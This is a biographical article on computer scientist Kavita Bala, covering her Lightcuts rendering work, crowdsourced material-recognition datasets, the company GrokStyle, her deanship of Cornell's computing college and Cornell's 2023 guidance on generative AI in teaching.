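# Kavita Bala: from computer graphics research to provost of Cornell University

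## Education and research on realistic computer images

Kavita Bala (born 1971) is a computer scientist who has been provost of Cornell University since 1 January 2025. The provost is the university's chief academic officer and ranks below the president. Bala became known in computer graphics for methods of computing images that look like photographs, and later worked on getting computers to recognise what a photograph shows. She also co-founded GrokStyle, which Facebook bought in 2019, and led Cornell's computing college from 2020 to 2024.

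Bala earned a Bachelor of Technology degree in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay in 1992, where she was the only woman in her class, and went on to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In a first-person profile in IIT Bombay's *The Visionary*, she recalls that she was thinking of doing research on compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into instructions a processor can run, but the faculty member she was working with left. Julie Dorsey and Seth Teller joined MIT around that time, and their work excited her, so she switched to graphics. They supervised her doctorate, which she completed in 1999. That year she moved to Cornell as a postdoctoral researcher in the Program of Computer Graphics, under Donald Greenberg, and in 2002 she joined the computer science faculty.

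### Rendering and the doctoral thesis

Rendering means computing an image from a description of a scene: its shapes, its materials and its lights. For each pixel, the program works out which surface point the camera sees and how much light leaves that point towards the camera. Light that arrives straight from a lamp is the easy part. In a real room much of the light has bounced first, off the ceiling, say, or off a red carpet that tints the wall beside it. Rendering that counts this bounced light as well goes by the name of global illumination. Dachsbacher, Křivánek and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Realistic Rendering with Many-Light Methods*, begin their survey with the equation that defines the problem:

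$$L(x,\omega) = L_e(x,\omega) + \int f_r(x,\omega,\omega')\,L_i(x,\omega')\cos\theta'\,d\omega'$$

The light $L$ leaving point $x$ in direction $\omega$ is the light the point emits, $L_e$, plus the share it reflects of the light $L_i$ arriving from every direction $\omega'$ above the surface. For each arriving direction, that share depends on the material's reflectance $f_r$ and the angle $\theta'$ at which the light strikes. The equation is hard to solve because the light arriving at one point is the light leaving another, so a program has to follow light from surface to surface.

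Bala later co-wrote a graduate textbook on the subject, *Advanced Global Illumination*, which has reached a second edition, according to IIT Bombay's *Prof. Kavita Bala*. When ACM SIGGRAPH, the field's professional society, gave her a career award, it praised the book as a classic in *SIGGRAPH 2020 Computer Graphics Achievement Award* (2020).

Her thesis, *Radiance interpolants for interactive scene editing and ray tracing* (1999), dealt with this repeated work. A ray tracer follows rays from the camera into the scene and computes each one separately, although neighbouring rays usually have nearly the same value. Bala's method stored computed values of radiance, the light travelling along a ray, and interpolated between them to estimate nearby rays, while keeping the error within a bound. Editing the scene, for example by moving a chair, makes some of the stored values invalid. *Interactive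 Ray-Traced Scene Editing Using Ray Segment Trees* (Bala, Dorsey and Teller, 1999) added a data structure that tracks which regions of space each stored interpolant depends on. After an edit, the program typically found the affected interpolants in 0.1 seconds and updated only those. Bala and colleagues measured a three- to fourfold speedup over the ordinary ray tracer, even when the viewpoint also changed.

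### Lightcuts

Lightcuts, the 2005 algorithm for which graphics researchers know Bala best, also combines approximation with a limit on the error. It builds on a technique that Dachsbacher and colleagues trace to a 1997 paper by Keller. The program traces random paths of light from the lamps and places an imaginary lamp, called a "virtual point light", wherever a path hits a surface, to represent the light bouncing off it. Adding up the direct light from all these point lights approximates the bounced light. Point lights can also stand in for a glowing panel or the sky. But an accurate picture may need thousands or millions of them, and a simple program checks every one for every surface point it draws.

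Walter, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Lightcuts* (2005), with Bala among the six authors, avoided most of those checks. The quantity to compute at a surface point is a sum over all the lights. Mikšík, in *Implementing Lightcuts*, an independent reimplementation from the Czech Technical University, writes it as

$$L = \sum_i M_i\,G_i\,V_i\,I_i$$

Here the material term $M_i$ is how strongly the surface reflects light from lamp $i$ towards the eye. The geometry term $G_i$ accounts for the weakening of light with distance and, if the lamp is aimed, its direction. The visibility term $V_i$ is 1 if light from the lamp can reach the point and 0 if something blocks it, which the program checks by tracing a "shadow ray" between the lamp and the point. $I_i$ is the lamp's intensity.

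Before rendering, the program arranges the lights in a binary tree. Starting with individual lights, it repeatedly joins the two lights or clusters that make the smallest new cluster, measuring size by brightness and direction as well as physical extent, until a single cluster, the root, contains every light. The program picks one light at random from each cluster to represent it, with brighter lights more likely to be chosen. To estimate a cluster's contribution, it computes the material, geometry and visibility terms for the representative alone and multiplies them by the summed intensity of the whole cluster. A "cut" through the tree is any set of clusters that includes each light exactly once.

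The right cut differs from one surface point to the next, so the program computes one for each point, starting from the root. Finding a cluster's exact error would require evaluating every light in it, so the program calculates an upper limit instead. It multiplies the cluster's total intensity by the largest material and geometry terms possible for any position within the cluster's bounds, assuming that nothing blocks the light. The cluster's true and estimated contributions both lie between zero and this limit, so they cannot differ by more than the limit. While any cluster's limit exceeds 2% of the total estimated light at the point, the program replaces the cluster that has the highest limit with its two children. The 2% applies to each cluster separately, so in principle many small errors could add up to more.

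Take four small lamps on a shelf, in a room where a window supplies most of the light. The four form one branch of the tree. At some point on the wall, the ceiling for the branch's root comes to 10% of the estimated total, so the program splits it into two pairs. The first pair has a ceiling of 1.5% and can stay as it is. The second has 3%, so the program splits it into its two lamps, and a single lamp has no clustering error. That leaves three evaluations instead of four. (A cluster's representative also represents one of its children, so each split brings in only one new lamp.)

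Saving one evaluation out of four is a small gain, but suppose each shelf lamp is replaced by a thousand tiny bulbs, packed close together and with the same total brightness. The ceilings barely change, because they depend on the summed intensity and the cluster's position, so a handful of evaluations now covers 4,000 lights. The size of the cut therefore depends only weakly on the number of lights. In tests on five complex scenes, Walter and colleagues accurately approximated hundreds of thousands of point lights with a few hundred shadow rays. A companion technique, reconstruction cuts, used the similarity of neighbouring parts of an image to reduce the number of rays to tens.

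In Mikšík's tests of his own version of Lightcuts, a staircase scene with 10,000 lights took 6 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes by the conventional method. The average cut was 185 clusters. A living room with 12,000 lights took 11 minutes 23 seconds, down from 1 hour 41 minutes. Building the tree took about a second. The speedups, about 17-fold and 9-fold, are well short of the 50-fold drop in the number of lights evaluated, presumably because computing ceilings and choosing cuts also takes time. In a third scene, loosening the error threshold from 2% to 10% cut the time from 7 minutes 31 seconds to 2 minutes 33 seconds, with no significant loss of quality in Mikšík's judgement.

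The method struggles in shadow. At a point in deep shadow the total light is close to zero, so an error limit of 2% of that total is very strict, yet the program still calculates the ceilings as if every lamp shone on the point unobstructed. It therefore keeps splitting clusters that contribute nothing, and implementers usually stop it at 1,000 clusters. Using the same representative throughout a picture also leaves structured errors that can show up in the soft edges of shadows. Mikšík chose at random among several representatives instead, which turns the errors into less noticeable noise. Dachsbacher and colleagues, two of whom also wrote Lightcuts, add that each new kind of material needs its own formula for the ceiling, which can be hard to find, and that the program builds every cut from scratch although neighbouring points often need almost the same one.

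### Successors, and the Autodesk renderer

Dachsbacher and colleagues credit Lightcuts as the first practical many-light method whose computation time grows much more slowly than the number of lights. It was not the first method to arrange lights in a hierarchy. *Importance Sampling of Many Lights with Adaptive Tree Splitting* (2018) lists a 1998 method by Paquette and colleagues as the predecessor of Lightcuts.

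Several later methods avoid the wasted work of building a new cut at every point. One pixel often needs many surface points, for example to blur a moving object, so Multidimensional Lightcuts (2006), by Walter, Arbree, Bala and Greenberg, clusters pairs of lights and points to process a whole pixel at once. Matrix Row-Column Sampling (2007) computes a single cut for the entire image from a sparse sample of it. This makes new materials easy to add and takes blocked light into account, but the sample can miss a highlight only a few pixels wide. LightSlice (2011) is a compromise that starts with a shared cut and refines it for each group of neighbouring points. Newer work still refers to Lightcuts. *Stochastic Barnes-Hut Approximation for Fast Summation on the GPU* (2025) likens the clustering in Lightcuts to the Barnes-Hut method, which physicists use to add up the gravity of many bodies by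 treating a distant group as one.

Accounts of Bala's career say Lightcuts became the core of the cloud renderer sold by Autodesk, a maker of design software. This is accurate for the service's early years, though the algorithm used was the 2006 successor, Multidimensional Lightcuts. Autodesk names that algorithm, with patented and secret extensions, in *How Illuminance Rendering Works in Revit*, a help page for its building-design program. According to ACM SIGGRAPH's *Adam Arbree*, Arbree, a co-author of both Lightcuts papers, designed and built the system, which Autodesk launched in September 2011. Autodesk's help page also describes a test by a daylighting firm in which the cloud service took about 10 minutes and the standard program, Radiance, took about four hours. This is the vendor's own account, and the comparison does not separate the algorithm's speed from that of the cloud computers.

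Autodesk may have stopped using the algorithm. Knauer (2018), in *New engine in Autodesk Rendering speeds Revit renders*, announced that a new engine would handle Revit's cloud images from 9 December 2018. Knauer named neither the old algorithm nor the new one, but the faults to be fixed included darkened corners and splotches of light where an area light sits close to a surface. Dachsbacher and colleagues describe the same faults in rendering with virtual point lights. The formula gives an enormous brightness when a point light is very near a surface, and capping that brightness makes corners too dark. The old engine's faults are therefore consistent with a many-light method.

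### What viewers notice, and why velvet looks like velvet

The 2% threshold in Lightcuts relies on people failing to notice small errors. Bala's next work on perception was less strict, allowing differences that viewers may notice as long as they do not matter to them. In *Visual equivalence* (2007), Ramanarayanan, Ferwerda and colleagues, including Bala, called two images visually equivalent if they convey the same impression of a scene, even when they are visibly different. If the room reflected in a lumpy metal vase is blurred, a viewer may see that the reflection has changed but still take it for the same vase in the same metal. Quality measures that compare an image with a physically exact reference would count the blur as an error. *Quantifying image quality in graphics* also criticizes such measures for penalizing slight shifts in brightness and contrast, which most observers hardly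 notice.

The team ran experiments on how an object's shape, material and lighting together inform people about its appearance. They changed the lighting by blurring or warping the illumination map, an image that records the light arriving from all around a scene. From the results they derived predictors of when a picture rendered with an altered map would be equivalent to one rendered with the original, then tested them on general scenes in a second study. Ferwerda, Ramanarayanan and colleagues (2008) reported in *Visual Equivalence* that the predictors reliably matched observers' judgements. The team also used the predictors to make Lightcuts more efficient. Blurring and warping are only two of the many approximations a renderer can make, and Ramanarayanan and colleagues described the work as first steps.

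Bala's research moved from lighting to materials with her work on cloth. In the IIT Bombay profile, she describes the puzzle as understanding why silk looks like silk and velvet looks like velvet. Graphics programs usually treat a surface as an infinitely thin sheet, which suits painted metal but not a thick, fuzzy tangle of fibres. The alternative was to write a special program for each fabric's structure, which took a lot of effort and produced cloth that looked too perfect.

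In *Building Volumetric Appearance Models of Fabric using Micro CT Imaging* (2011), Zhao, Jakob, Bala and colleagues instead measured the structure. They put a fraction of a square centimetre of fabric through a micro-CT scanner, which uses X-rays to build a three-dimensional picture fine enough to show single fibres. Such a scan cost a few hundred dollars. It records only density, so it does not distinguish black cloth from white. A filter then found the direction of the fibre at each spot and helped to remove noise. Three values remained to be set for the whole sample, corresponding to the fibres' colour, their roughness and the cloth's opacity. The program rendered the sample repeatedly, adjusting these values until the result matched a photograph of another piece of the same cloth. It then tiled the small patch over a larger surface, with random turns or shifts to hide the repetition.

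The method for matching the photograph was crude. It used only the average and spread of the pixel values in one rectangle, according to the 2014 version of *Building Volumetric Appearance Models of Fabric Using Micro CT Imaging*, written for a wider computing readership. Nobody measured how satin or velvet scatters light, yet the characteristic highlights of both appeared in the rendered images. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the fibres produces much of what people recognise as satin or velvet. The method assumed that a fabric contains one type of fibre, and someone had to choose the camera position, the lighting and the rectangle by hand. By then Bala had also begun working on having computers identify materials in ordinary photographs.

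## Recognising materials and products in photographs, and the company GrokStyle

Recognising materials in a photograph is the reverse of rendering, because a program must infer the scene from the image alone. Many scenes could have produced the same image. A grey patch on a wall may be grey paint in bright light or white paint in shadow. People usually judge such cases correctly without knowing how, and Bala's group set out to collect those judgements in large numbers. Steele (2013), in *Crowdsourcing creates a database of surfaces*, reports that Bala planned to understand how people perceive materials, then write programs that recognise materials and others that produce convincing images of them.

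### Labels from the crowd

For *OpenSurfaces* (2013), the group, including Bell and Upchurch, collected about 100,000 photos tagged with terms such as "kitchen" and "living room" from the photo-sharing site Flickr. About 2,000 people hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, outlined surfaces in the photos and named the materials. *OpenSurfaces* also records how each surface reflects light, which way it faces and what object it belongs to.

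Much of the work went into designing the questions. According to Steele, workers in different countries used different words for the same wall, so others might enter "concrete" or "plaster" for what Americans call "drywall". The group replaced free text with a menu and let workers set shininess and roughness with sliders. The cost of adding a material fell from about $3 to 10 cents, and the database grew to more than 25,000 annotated images.

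Researchers call the grey wall problem intrinsic image decomposition. A pixel's brightness is roughly the material's reflectance (the fraction of light it sends back) multiplied by the shading (how much light falls on it). A program must recover both values from the brightness alone. True values are hard to measure in real rooms, so earlier test sets covered few materials and objects. In *Intrinsic images in the wild*, Bell, Bala and Snavely (2014) asked crowd workers for an easier judgement, which was whether one of two points in a photo had a darker material or both were the same. People answer fairly consistently even when one point lies in shadow. The team turned millions of these comparisons, on 5,230 mostly indoor photos, into a public benchmark. The team's own algorithm outperformed a range of the best existing ones.

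Li and Snavely (2018) later pointed out that such comparisons cover only scattered points and are difficult to collect accurately at scale. They instead built a training set of over 20,000 rendered indoor images. The exact reflectance and lighting of every point in a rendered image are known, because the renderer uses them to compute the image. Techniques from computer graphics, Bala's earlier field, thus supplied training data for her later one.

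The largest of the three datasets, the Materials in Context Database (MINC), corrected an imbalance in OpenSurfaces. Workers on OpenSurfaces had chosen which surfaces to outline, so its 105,000 outlines included nearly 20,000 of wood but only tens of water. In *Material Recognition in the Wild with the Materials in Context Database*, Bell, Upchurch and colleagues (2014) added photos from the interior design website Houzz and asked workers for single clicks, which are faster and cheaper than outlines. Workers first picked out photos containing a given material and then clicked on it. Other workers named the material at each click without seeing the earlier answer. The team identified careless workers by including hidden questions with known answers. Each annotation cost about a third of a cent. Many workers could not tell granite from marble or stone from concrete, so the team merged those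 categories.

The resulting dataset had 3 million image patches in 23 categories. The team used it to further train convolutional neural networks, which learn layers of image filters from examples. These networks had already been trained to recognise objects. The best one classified the material at a patch's centre with 85.2% accuracy, averaged with equal weight for each category. Accuracy ranged from 97.3% for sky to 70.9% for plastic.

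To label a whole photo, which is harder, the program moved the network across it at three scales and averaged the resulting probabilities. It then chose a label for every pixel, balancing those probabilities against a penalty for giving different labels to nearby pixels of similar colour. With two networks combined, the method reached 73.1% accuracy.

When the team used equal numbers of patches from every category, a ninth of the training data gave an accuracy only 1.7% lower. The networks transferred badly between datasets. The older Flickr Material Database, 1,000 hand-picked photos, shares ten categories with MINC. On those categories, a network trained on MINC scored 85.0% on MINC but 41.7% on the Flickr set. A network trained on the Flickr set scored 66.5% on that set but 26.1% on MINC. Bell and colleagues emphasised the 26.1% result as evidence that a small collection was not enough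 for real-world photos. Together, the results suggest that each network had partly learned how photos in one collection tend to look. Researchers still use the three datasets for comparison, but newer systems increasingly learn from denser labels, rendered images or huge collections of images paired with text.

### Matching a room to a catalogue

Bell and Bala's *Learning visual similarity for product design with convolutional neural networks* (2015) describes a way to identify a product that a shopper likes in a photo, such as a lamp. A catalogue shows the lamp alone on a white background, but in someone's living room it may stand at another angle, in yellow light, half behind a sofa. Comparing the two photos pixel by pixel is therefore little use. Bell and Bala instead trained a neural network to give each photo an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, so that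 the two photos of the lamp get nearby positions.

The training data came from Houzz. *Tues, Mar 15* (2016), a page of summaries on a course blog, describes 3 million room photos and 6 million product photos, with tags linking about 200,000 items in the rooms to their product photos. Crowd workers checked the tags and drew boxes around the items. Each matching pair consisted of an item cropped from a room photo and the catalogue photo of the same product. Each non-matching pair consisted of a cropped item and a randomly chosen photo of a different product.

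Two copies of one network process a pair, one image each. The copies share all their internal settings, so any adjustment to one applies to the other, and researchers call the arrangement a siamese network. A formula called the contrastive loss then scores how badly the two embeddings are placed. In a standard form it is

$$L = \sum_{(q,p)} \lVert x_q - x_p \rVert^2 + \sum_{(q,n)} \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \lVert x_q - x_n \rVert^2\right)$$

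Here $x_q$ is the embedding of the item in the room, $x_p$ that of the same product in the catalogue and $x_n$ that of a different product. The first sum penalises matching pairs for being far apart. The second penalises non-matching pairs for being closer than a chosen distance $m$, called the margin.

Suppose the margin is 1. A photo of a chair in a room lies 0.5 from the chair's catalogue photo, which adds 0.25 to the loss. A stool lies 0.6 from the chair and adds 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. A lamp at a distance of 1.3 is beyond the margin and adds nothing. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total, which pulls the chair's two photos together and pushes the stool away, but leaves the lamp alone. The second sum prevents the network from reducing the loss to zero by putting every image at the same point. Without the margin, the network could keep lowering the loss forever by pushing apart products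 that are already easy to distinguish. The best version of the network also learned to identify each product's category.

The program computes the embeddings of all catalogue photos once and stores them. When a user draws a box around an item, the program embeds that part of the photo and returns the products whose embeddings lie nearest. It can also find rooms that contain a given product, or search across categories, for example for the bookcase whose embedding is nearest to that of a given chair.

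Bell and Bala tested how often the right product appeared among the nearest results. A student's summary on another course blog, *Wed Mar 16 Learning Visual Similarity* (2016), puts the rate at under 10% when the program gave one answer and around 25% when it gave 20, which beat the baseline. A shopper who looked through 20 results would therefore find the exact product about one time in four, though a similar one might do just as well. Judging by a comparison with people's opinions, the network also seemed to pick up some sense of decorative style, although it was trained only to match products. But a chair and a rug can suit each other without looking alike, and a network cannot learn that from matching photos of one product.

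Lagunas (2017) adapted the approach to icons in *A Computational Model of Icons Appearance*, training a siamese network to group them by style and comparing three images at a time instead of two. Online shops still search by nearest embedding, but they use newer networks to produce the embeddings. *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a live test on a shopping site that compared the existing encoder with one from a model that handles both images and text. Clicks on recommendations were 50% higher with the new encoder, and the rate of purchases was 14% higher.

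### GrokStyle and its sale to Facebook

Bala and Bell founded GrokStyle about a year after their paper to sell this kind of recognition to retailers. In TechHQ's *From academia to acquisition*, Bala explains that ordinary image recognition could detect a table in a room, but GrokStyle aimed to identify which table it was, such as IKEA's Mammut. IKEA became one of the company's first partners, in a deal that DevClass' *Facebook eyes up, swallows retail visual AI specialist GrokStyle* dates to roughly early 2018. GrokStyle supplied visual search for IKEA's augmented reality app, which overlays furniture on the phone's view of a room. A user could photograph a chair, find similar ones in the catalogue and see how they would look at home.

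Bala left GrokStyle in July 2018, according to DevClass, which cites LinkedIn. She became chair of Cornell's computer science department the same year. On 8 February 2019, Gurman (2019) reported in *Facebook’s Artificial Intelligence Grows With Acquisition of Visual Shopping Startup GrokStyle* that Facebook had confirmed the purchase but declined to give the price. GrokStyle announced on its website that it was "winding down" its business and that its team and technology would live on, but did not name the buyer. VentureBeat called the deal an "acqui-hire", a purchase made largely to recruit a company's staff. Bell had already joined Facebook as a research scientist in January, according to Facebook AI's *Sean Bell*.

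### GrokNet

In May 2020 Facebook announced GrokNet, a recognition system for its shopping services. Most product recognition systems then handled one kind of goods, such as fashion or furniture. Facebook wanted a single network for everything sold on Marketplace, its service where users buy and sell goods. Facebook AI's *Powered by AI* (2020) describes training the network on seven datasets with 83 loss functions, each scoring a different task. Improving performance on one task can worsen it on another, so the team gave the difficult tasks more images and more weight.

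There were also far too many products for people to label every photo. To get more training data, the team used a program that found likely products in photos, compared them with a list of known ones, and added sufficiently close matches to the training set. The finished network predicts a product's category and attributes, and produces an embedding of only 256 bits for finding the same or similar products. When a seller uploads a photo, GrokNet suggests details such as colour and material for the listing.

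*GrokNet* (Bell, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the GrokNet system was 2.1 times as accurate at matching exact products as Facebook's previous product recognition system. Facebook also said it could now recognise 90% of the colours and other attributes in home and garden listings, up from 33%. The earlier system relied on the listings' text, so part of that gain may come from using the photos. *Advancing AI to make shopping easier for everyone* (Facebook AI, 2021) says that by June 2021 GrokNet was also tagging products and showing shoppers similar ones, and that Facebook planned to bring visual search to Instagram.

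It is only partly clear how much of GrokStyle went into GrokNet. Bell co-founded GrokStyle and is the first of GrokNet's nine authors, but Bala is not among them. When Facebook bought GrokStyle, it said the team and technology would contribute to its AI work. Both systems search by comparing embeddings, although that was a common technique by 2020. TechHQ says GrokNet "builds off" GrokStyle's technology, and in the same article Bala speaks of the journey from an academic solution to a product in use on Marketplace. But Facebook's announcement of GrokNet does not mention GrokStyle. The shared "Grok" name and Bell's role make it likely that GrokNet drew on GrokStyle in some way, but they do not establish that Facebook reused its code, data or trained networks.

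### Fashion trends and satellite images

Bala's university research also moved from furniture to clothing. *StreetStyle* (2017), which she co-wrote, used millions of photos to explore how people dress around the world. *GeoStyle* (2019), which she also co-wrote, followed clothing over time. Its dataset contains 7.7 million Instagram and Flickr photos of people in 44 cities from July 2013 to May 2016, according to *From Paris to Berlin* (2020), which used the dataset to study how cities influence one another's fashions. A program labelled each photo with 46 attributes, such as colours, patterns and types of garment.

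GeoStyle fits a curve to the popularity of each style or attribute in each city. It extends the curve to make forecasts, and those for the following 26 weeks had smaller errors than the forecasts of the comparison methods. A sudden departure from the curve suggests an event, and distinctive words in that week's captions help to identify it. The program detected the Durga Puja festival in Kolkata and fashion week in Mumbai this way. A rise in people wearing glasses with sleeveless tops in Austin pointed to the city's ACL festival.

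Results like these depend on pictures that people posted for other reasons. Bala told TechHQ that "privacy claims on different data" were among the unexpected difficulties of turning research into a product for large-scale use. She said an academic paper can leave out much of the mess of the real world.

Two papers from 2025 deal with scientific uses of AI. Neural networks can make good predictions without showing which factors matter. *DiSciPLE* (2025) describes a method for finding programs that scientists can read. A language model proposes candidate programs, the method scores them against data, and the better ones form the basis of the next round. The resulting programs beat all the other interpretable methods in the comparison, and they beat a deep neural network at estimating population density. They also modelled differences in population better than the other methods did in regions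 outside the training data.

The other paper, *Towards LLM Agents for Earth Observation*, is about language models that use software tools to analyse satellite data and answer questions about Earth. *EO-Gym* (2026), which presents an environment for testing such agents, lists it among earlier work. According to *OpenEarth-Agent* (March 2026), most existing agents depended on a fixed set of tools and idealised test conditions, and struggled to carry out real-world tasks from start to finish.

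### Honours

The Association for Computing Machinery, computing's main professional society, made Bala a Fellow in 2019. Its graphics branch, SIGGRAPH, gave her the Computer Graphics Achievement Award in 2020 for work on rendering, material modelling, perception and visual recognition. In the citation, SIGGRAPH singled out Lightcuts and visual equivalence, described her use of crowdsourced data as influential, and said her work on recognising style powered GrokStyle. That year she also joined the SIGGRAPH Academy, which honours major contributors to computer graphics.

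IIT Bombay named her a Distinguished Alumnus in 2021, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her in computer science in 2025. In *Kavita Bala*, the Academy credits her with fundamental contributions to recognising materials and styles in images and to modelling complex materials. The Rubin Museum of Art in New York has also featured her 3D mandalas, according to ACM SIGGRAPH's *SIGGRAPH Spotlight* (2025).

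The 2015 paper with Bell won a SIGGRAPH Test-of-Time Award in 2025, one of four chosen from papers presented at SIGGRAPH's conferences between 2013 and 2015. In *SIGGRAPH 2025 Technical Papers Awards* (2025), ACM SIGGRAPH describes it as one of the first papers to bring modern convolutional networks to the conference and praises its advances in training them and in collecting data through crowdsourcing.

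## Department chair and dean of computing, 2018 to 2024

As chair of computer science from 2018 to 2020, Bala grew the department's work in robotics and AI, according to a biography published by eCornell, the university's online-education arm. She also gave undergraduates more opportunities to do research and start companies, and expanded efforts to make the faculty and student body more diverse.

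In 2020 Cornell made her dean of the Faculty of Computing and Information Science. According to American Kahani's *Cornell Names Kavita Bala Dean of Computing and Information Science*, she started on 15 August and succeeded Jon Kleinberg, a computer science professor who had been interim dean for a year. She wanted more research and teaching across disciplines, and closer ties between Cornell's main campus in Ithaca and Cornell Tech, its New York City campus. She also wanted to broaden participation in computing, and spoke of a responsibility to address inequities in the field.

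### From faculty to college

Cornell had set up the faculty in 1999, despite early opposition from many engineering and arts professors. It had a dean, departments and professors, but no undergraduates of its own. Students who wanted to major in computer science applied to and graduated from one of Cornell's colleges, such as Engineering or Arts and Sciences.

In December 2020, four months after Bala took over, Ann Bowers gave at least $100 million and Cornell turned the faculty into a college named after her. Bowers, who graduated from Cornell in 1959, had run human resources at Intel and later became one of Apple's first vice presidents. Martha Pollack, then Cornell's president, wrote in *A Transformational Gift* that the money would help pay for a new building and add to the endowment for students and faculty. The university also promised several years of funding from its own budget. According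 to Cornell's biography of Bala, she helped secure the gift, though Pollack recalls meeting Bowers in her own first year as president, well before Bala became dean.

The new name did not change how students earned their degrees. Cornell University's *Courses of Study 2024-2025* lists computer science as part of the Bowers college, but students majoring in it were still enrolled in Engineering or in Arts and Sciences. Those in Engineering needed at least 121 credits to graduate.

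Bowers gained the power to grant its own degrees, instead of relying on another college to do so, in December 2025, eleven months after Bala left to become provost. Cornell credits the change to her leadership, and its biography of her gave the date in advance. The change does not by itself mean that Bowers admits its own first-year students or that computing majors elsewhere at Cornell have to transfer.

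### How much the college grew

The best-known figures for Bala's deanship come from Cornell's own biographies. The eCornell biography says she expanded the faculty by 30% in a highly competitive hiring market, but it doesn't give the starting number or the years covered. In 2022, the college's three departments (computer science, information science, and statistics and data science) had about 120 faculty members, roughly half of them in computer science.

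The figures for student numbers are more clearly dated, though they also come from Cornell officials. In 2022 Bala told Tompkins Weekly, for *Cornell announces new planned science building*, that the college had passed 2,000 majors that spring and that enrolment had grown sixfold in a decade. Most of that decade came before she became dean, and around the time of the gift Pollack was already reporting that the number of students in computing courses had quadrupled in ten years. By 2024 the college had about 2,400 majors.

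Pollack also wrote that half of Cornell's undergraduates took at least one computing course during their studies. Tompkins Weekly, quoting Cornell, gave the figure as 76% in 2022. The two figures probably count different things, since such a large jump in so short a time is unlikely.

Women already made up 43% of the college's majors when Bowers made her gift, after the number of women majoring in computing had risen nearly fourteenfold in a decade. In 2024 the share was 44%, which eCornell describes as more than twice the national average. Bala therefore inherited most of this achievement, though her college kept the proportion high as it grew. Students from underrepresented groups made up 18% of majors in 2024, but without an earlier figure for comparison, it is hard to tell how much she affected that share.

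Bala also helped establish the Bowers CIS Undergraduate Research Experience (BURE), a programme meant to give more undergraduates access to summer research. Both eCornell and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences list it among her achievements as dean, but neither says how many students have taken part.

The most visible result of the growth is a four-storey, 135,000-square-foot building beside Gates Hall, the college's existing home. Bala told Tompkins Weekly that faculty and staff were scattered across the campus and that a single complex would bring the three departments together. The plans included robotics space, workshops and rooms for hands-on teaching. Bowers's gift paid for much of the building. Steve and Alexi Conine and Niraj and Jill Shah gave the college another $10 million between them, according to CNYBJ, a business journal for central New York. The site had been Cornell's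 baseball field, so the university moved the team farther from the central campus. The building opened in summer 2025, after Bala had become provost.

### The Cornell AI Initiative

Cornell launched its AI Initiative in 2021, with Bala as lead dean. It aims to connect people working on AI across the university's campuses, in research, education and policy. Concordia, an organisation that runs policy summits, mentions agriculture, law and cognitive science alongside computing and robotics in its 2026 biography of Bala. The initiative thus extended an idea behind the computing faculty, which from the start had combined the study of computers with the study of their effects on society.

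The initiative's main results for students were two minors, or secondary subjects, open across the university: one in AI and another, AI in Society, that was due to start in 2025. For researchers, it helped set up a programme on AI in cardiovascular medicine with the hospital system NewYork-Presbyterian, and the Schmidt AI in Science programme for postdoctoral researchers.

Accounts differ slightly on Bala's role in this. News India Times' *AI expert Kavita Bala named provost of Cornell University*, which follows Cornell's announcement of September 2024, says that she created the minors and established both research programmes. The eCornell biography says she "worked toward" them, which is probably more accurate for a dean working in a programme shared by many colleges. She still leads the initiative as provost, now with Thorsten Joachims, the vice provost for AI strategy, according to *Cornell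 launches AI fellows initiative backed by $1.25 million donor gift* (2026).

### The 2023 guidance on generative AI in teaching

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after Cornell's instructors had set their course rules for the term. In spring 2023 Bala co-chaired a committee that the administration had assembled from across the university to recommend how classes should use generative AI. AI Alliance's *GenAI in Education* describes the aim as developing norms and best practices. The committee had to judge what the technology could and could not do for teaching, how it affected learning and what ethical problems it raised.

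Its report, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Education and Pedagogy*, suggested that each instructor choose whether to prohibit generative AI, allow it with attribution or encourage it, according to the news site Inside Higher Ed. All instructors were to tell students when they could use AI, how to credit it, how to check its output and which uses would break the academic integrity rules.

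The committee reasoned from what students are supposed to learn. Problem sets and research essays exist to build skills, and a student who hands them to a chatbot misses the practice. The committee saw the greatest risk of cheating and the best case for a ban in these assignments. But many students will go on to work in industries that use generative AI, so the committee also wanted instructors to rethink their goals, give more weight to critical thinking and other higher-level skills, and teach the technology's faults so that students would not accept its answers without question.

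A chatbot can check a student's code or explain what a piece of code does. It can also write the whole program, and a student who lets it do so may never learn to write working code that others can maintain. The committee advised using AI as a tutor, not as the sole author. In writing courses, the committee saw a use for it in planning, outlining, editing and individual feedback. It discouraged instructors from using AI to assess students' work.

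Instructors who banned AI could not count on software to catch students who used it. Detectors look for statistical patterns in a text and cannot establish who wrote it. The committee advised against them because a false accusation is unfair to the student and damages trust in the classroom. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only 2% of honest essays would lead to ten false accusations per assignment in a course with 500 honest students. Cornell's Center for Teaching Innovation, which trains instructors, gave the same advice in August 2023. According to *Cornell Professors Reexamine Academic Policies Amid Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2023), an article in the student newspaper The Cornell Daily Sun, the center cited a Cornell study which found that students could easily get around detectors and that the software sometimes flagged original work.

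The committee instead suggested assignments tied closely to what happened in class, or oral exams, timed written exams and essays written in the classroom. It also wanted instructors to explain why doing the work unaided was worth the effort. Exams and in-class essays can be harder for students with disabilities and students still learning English, so the committee asked instructors to plan for accommodations. Banning AI tools also disadvantages some of these students, because the tools can support those who have difficulty with cognitive processing.

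Privacy was another consideration in choosing a policy. In January 2024, a separate Cornell task force, on AI in administration, warned that without broad access to safe AI tools, people would probably find their own, and that unvetted tools could put Cornell's data at significant risk, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Task Force Recommends Using Artificial Intelligence in Admissions* (2024). The same argument applies to a class, since an instructor who encourages AI without providing a tool leaves students to decide which tools to trust with their work.

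### Should each instructor decide?

Instructors who are given the choice also have to make it work. Magnus Fiskesjö, an anthropology professor, told the Sun in 2023 that he no longer felt able to set take-home papers. He thought most students were honest, but he could not tell whose writing was their own. Having students write essays in class solves that problem, but Oswaldo Grajeda, a student whose professor had made this change, wished he could write in his dorm, with more time to think. Even so, he thought that students should use AI little or not at all.

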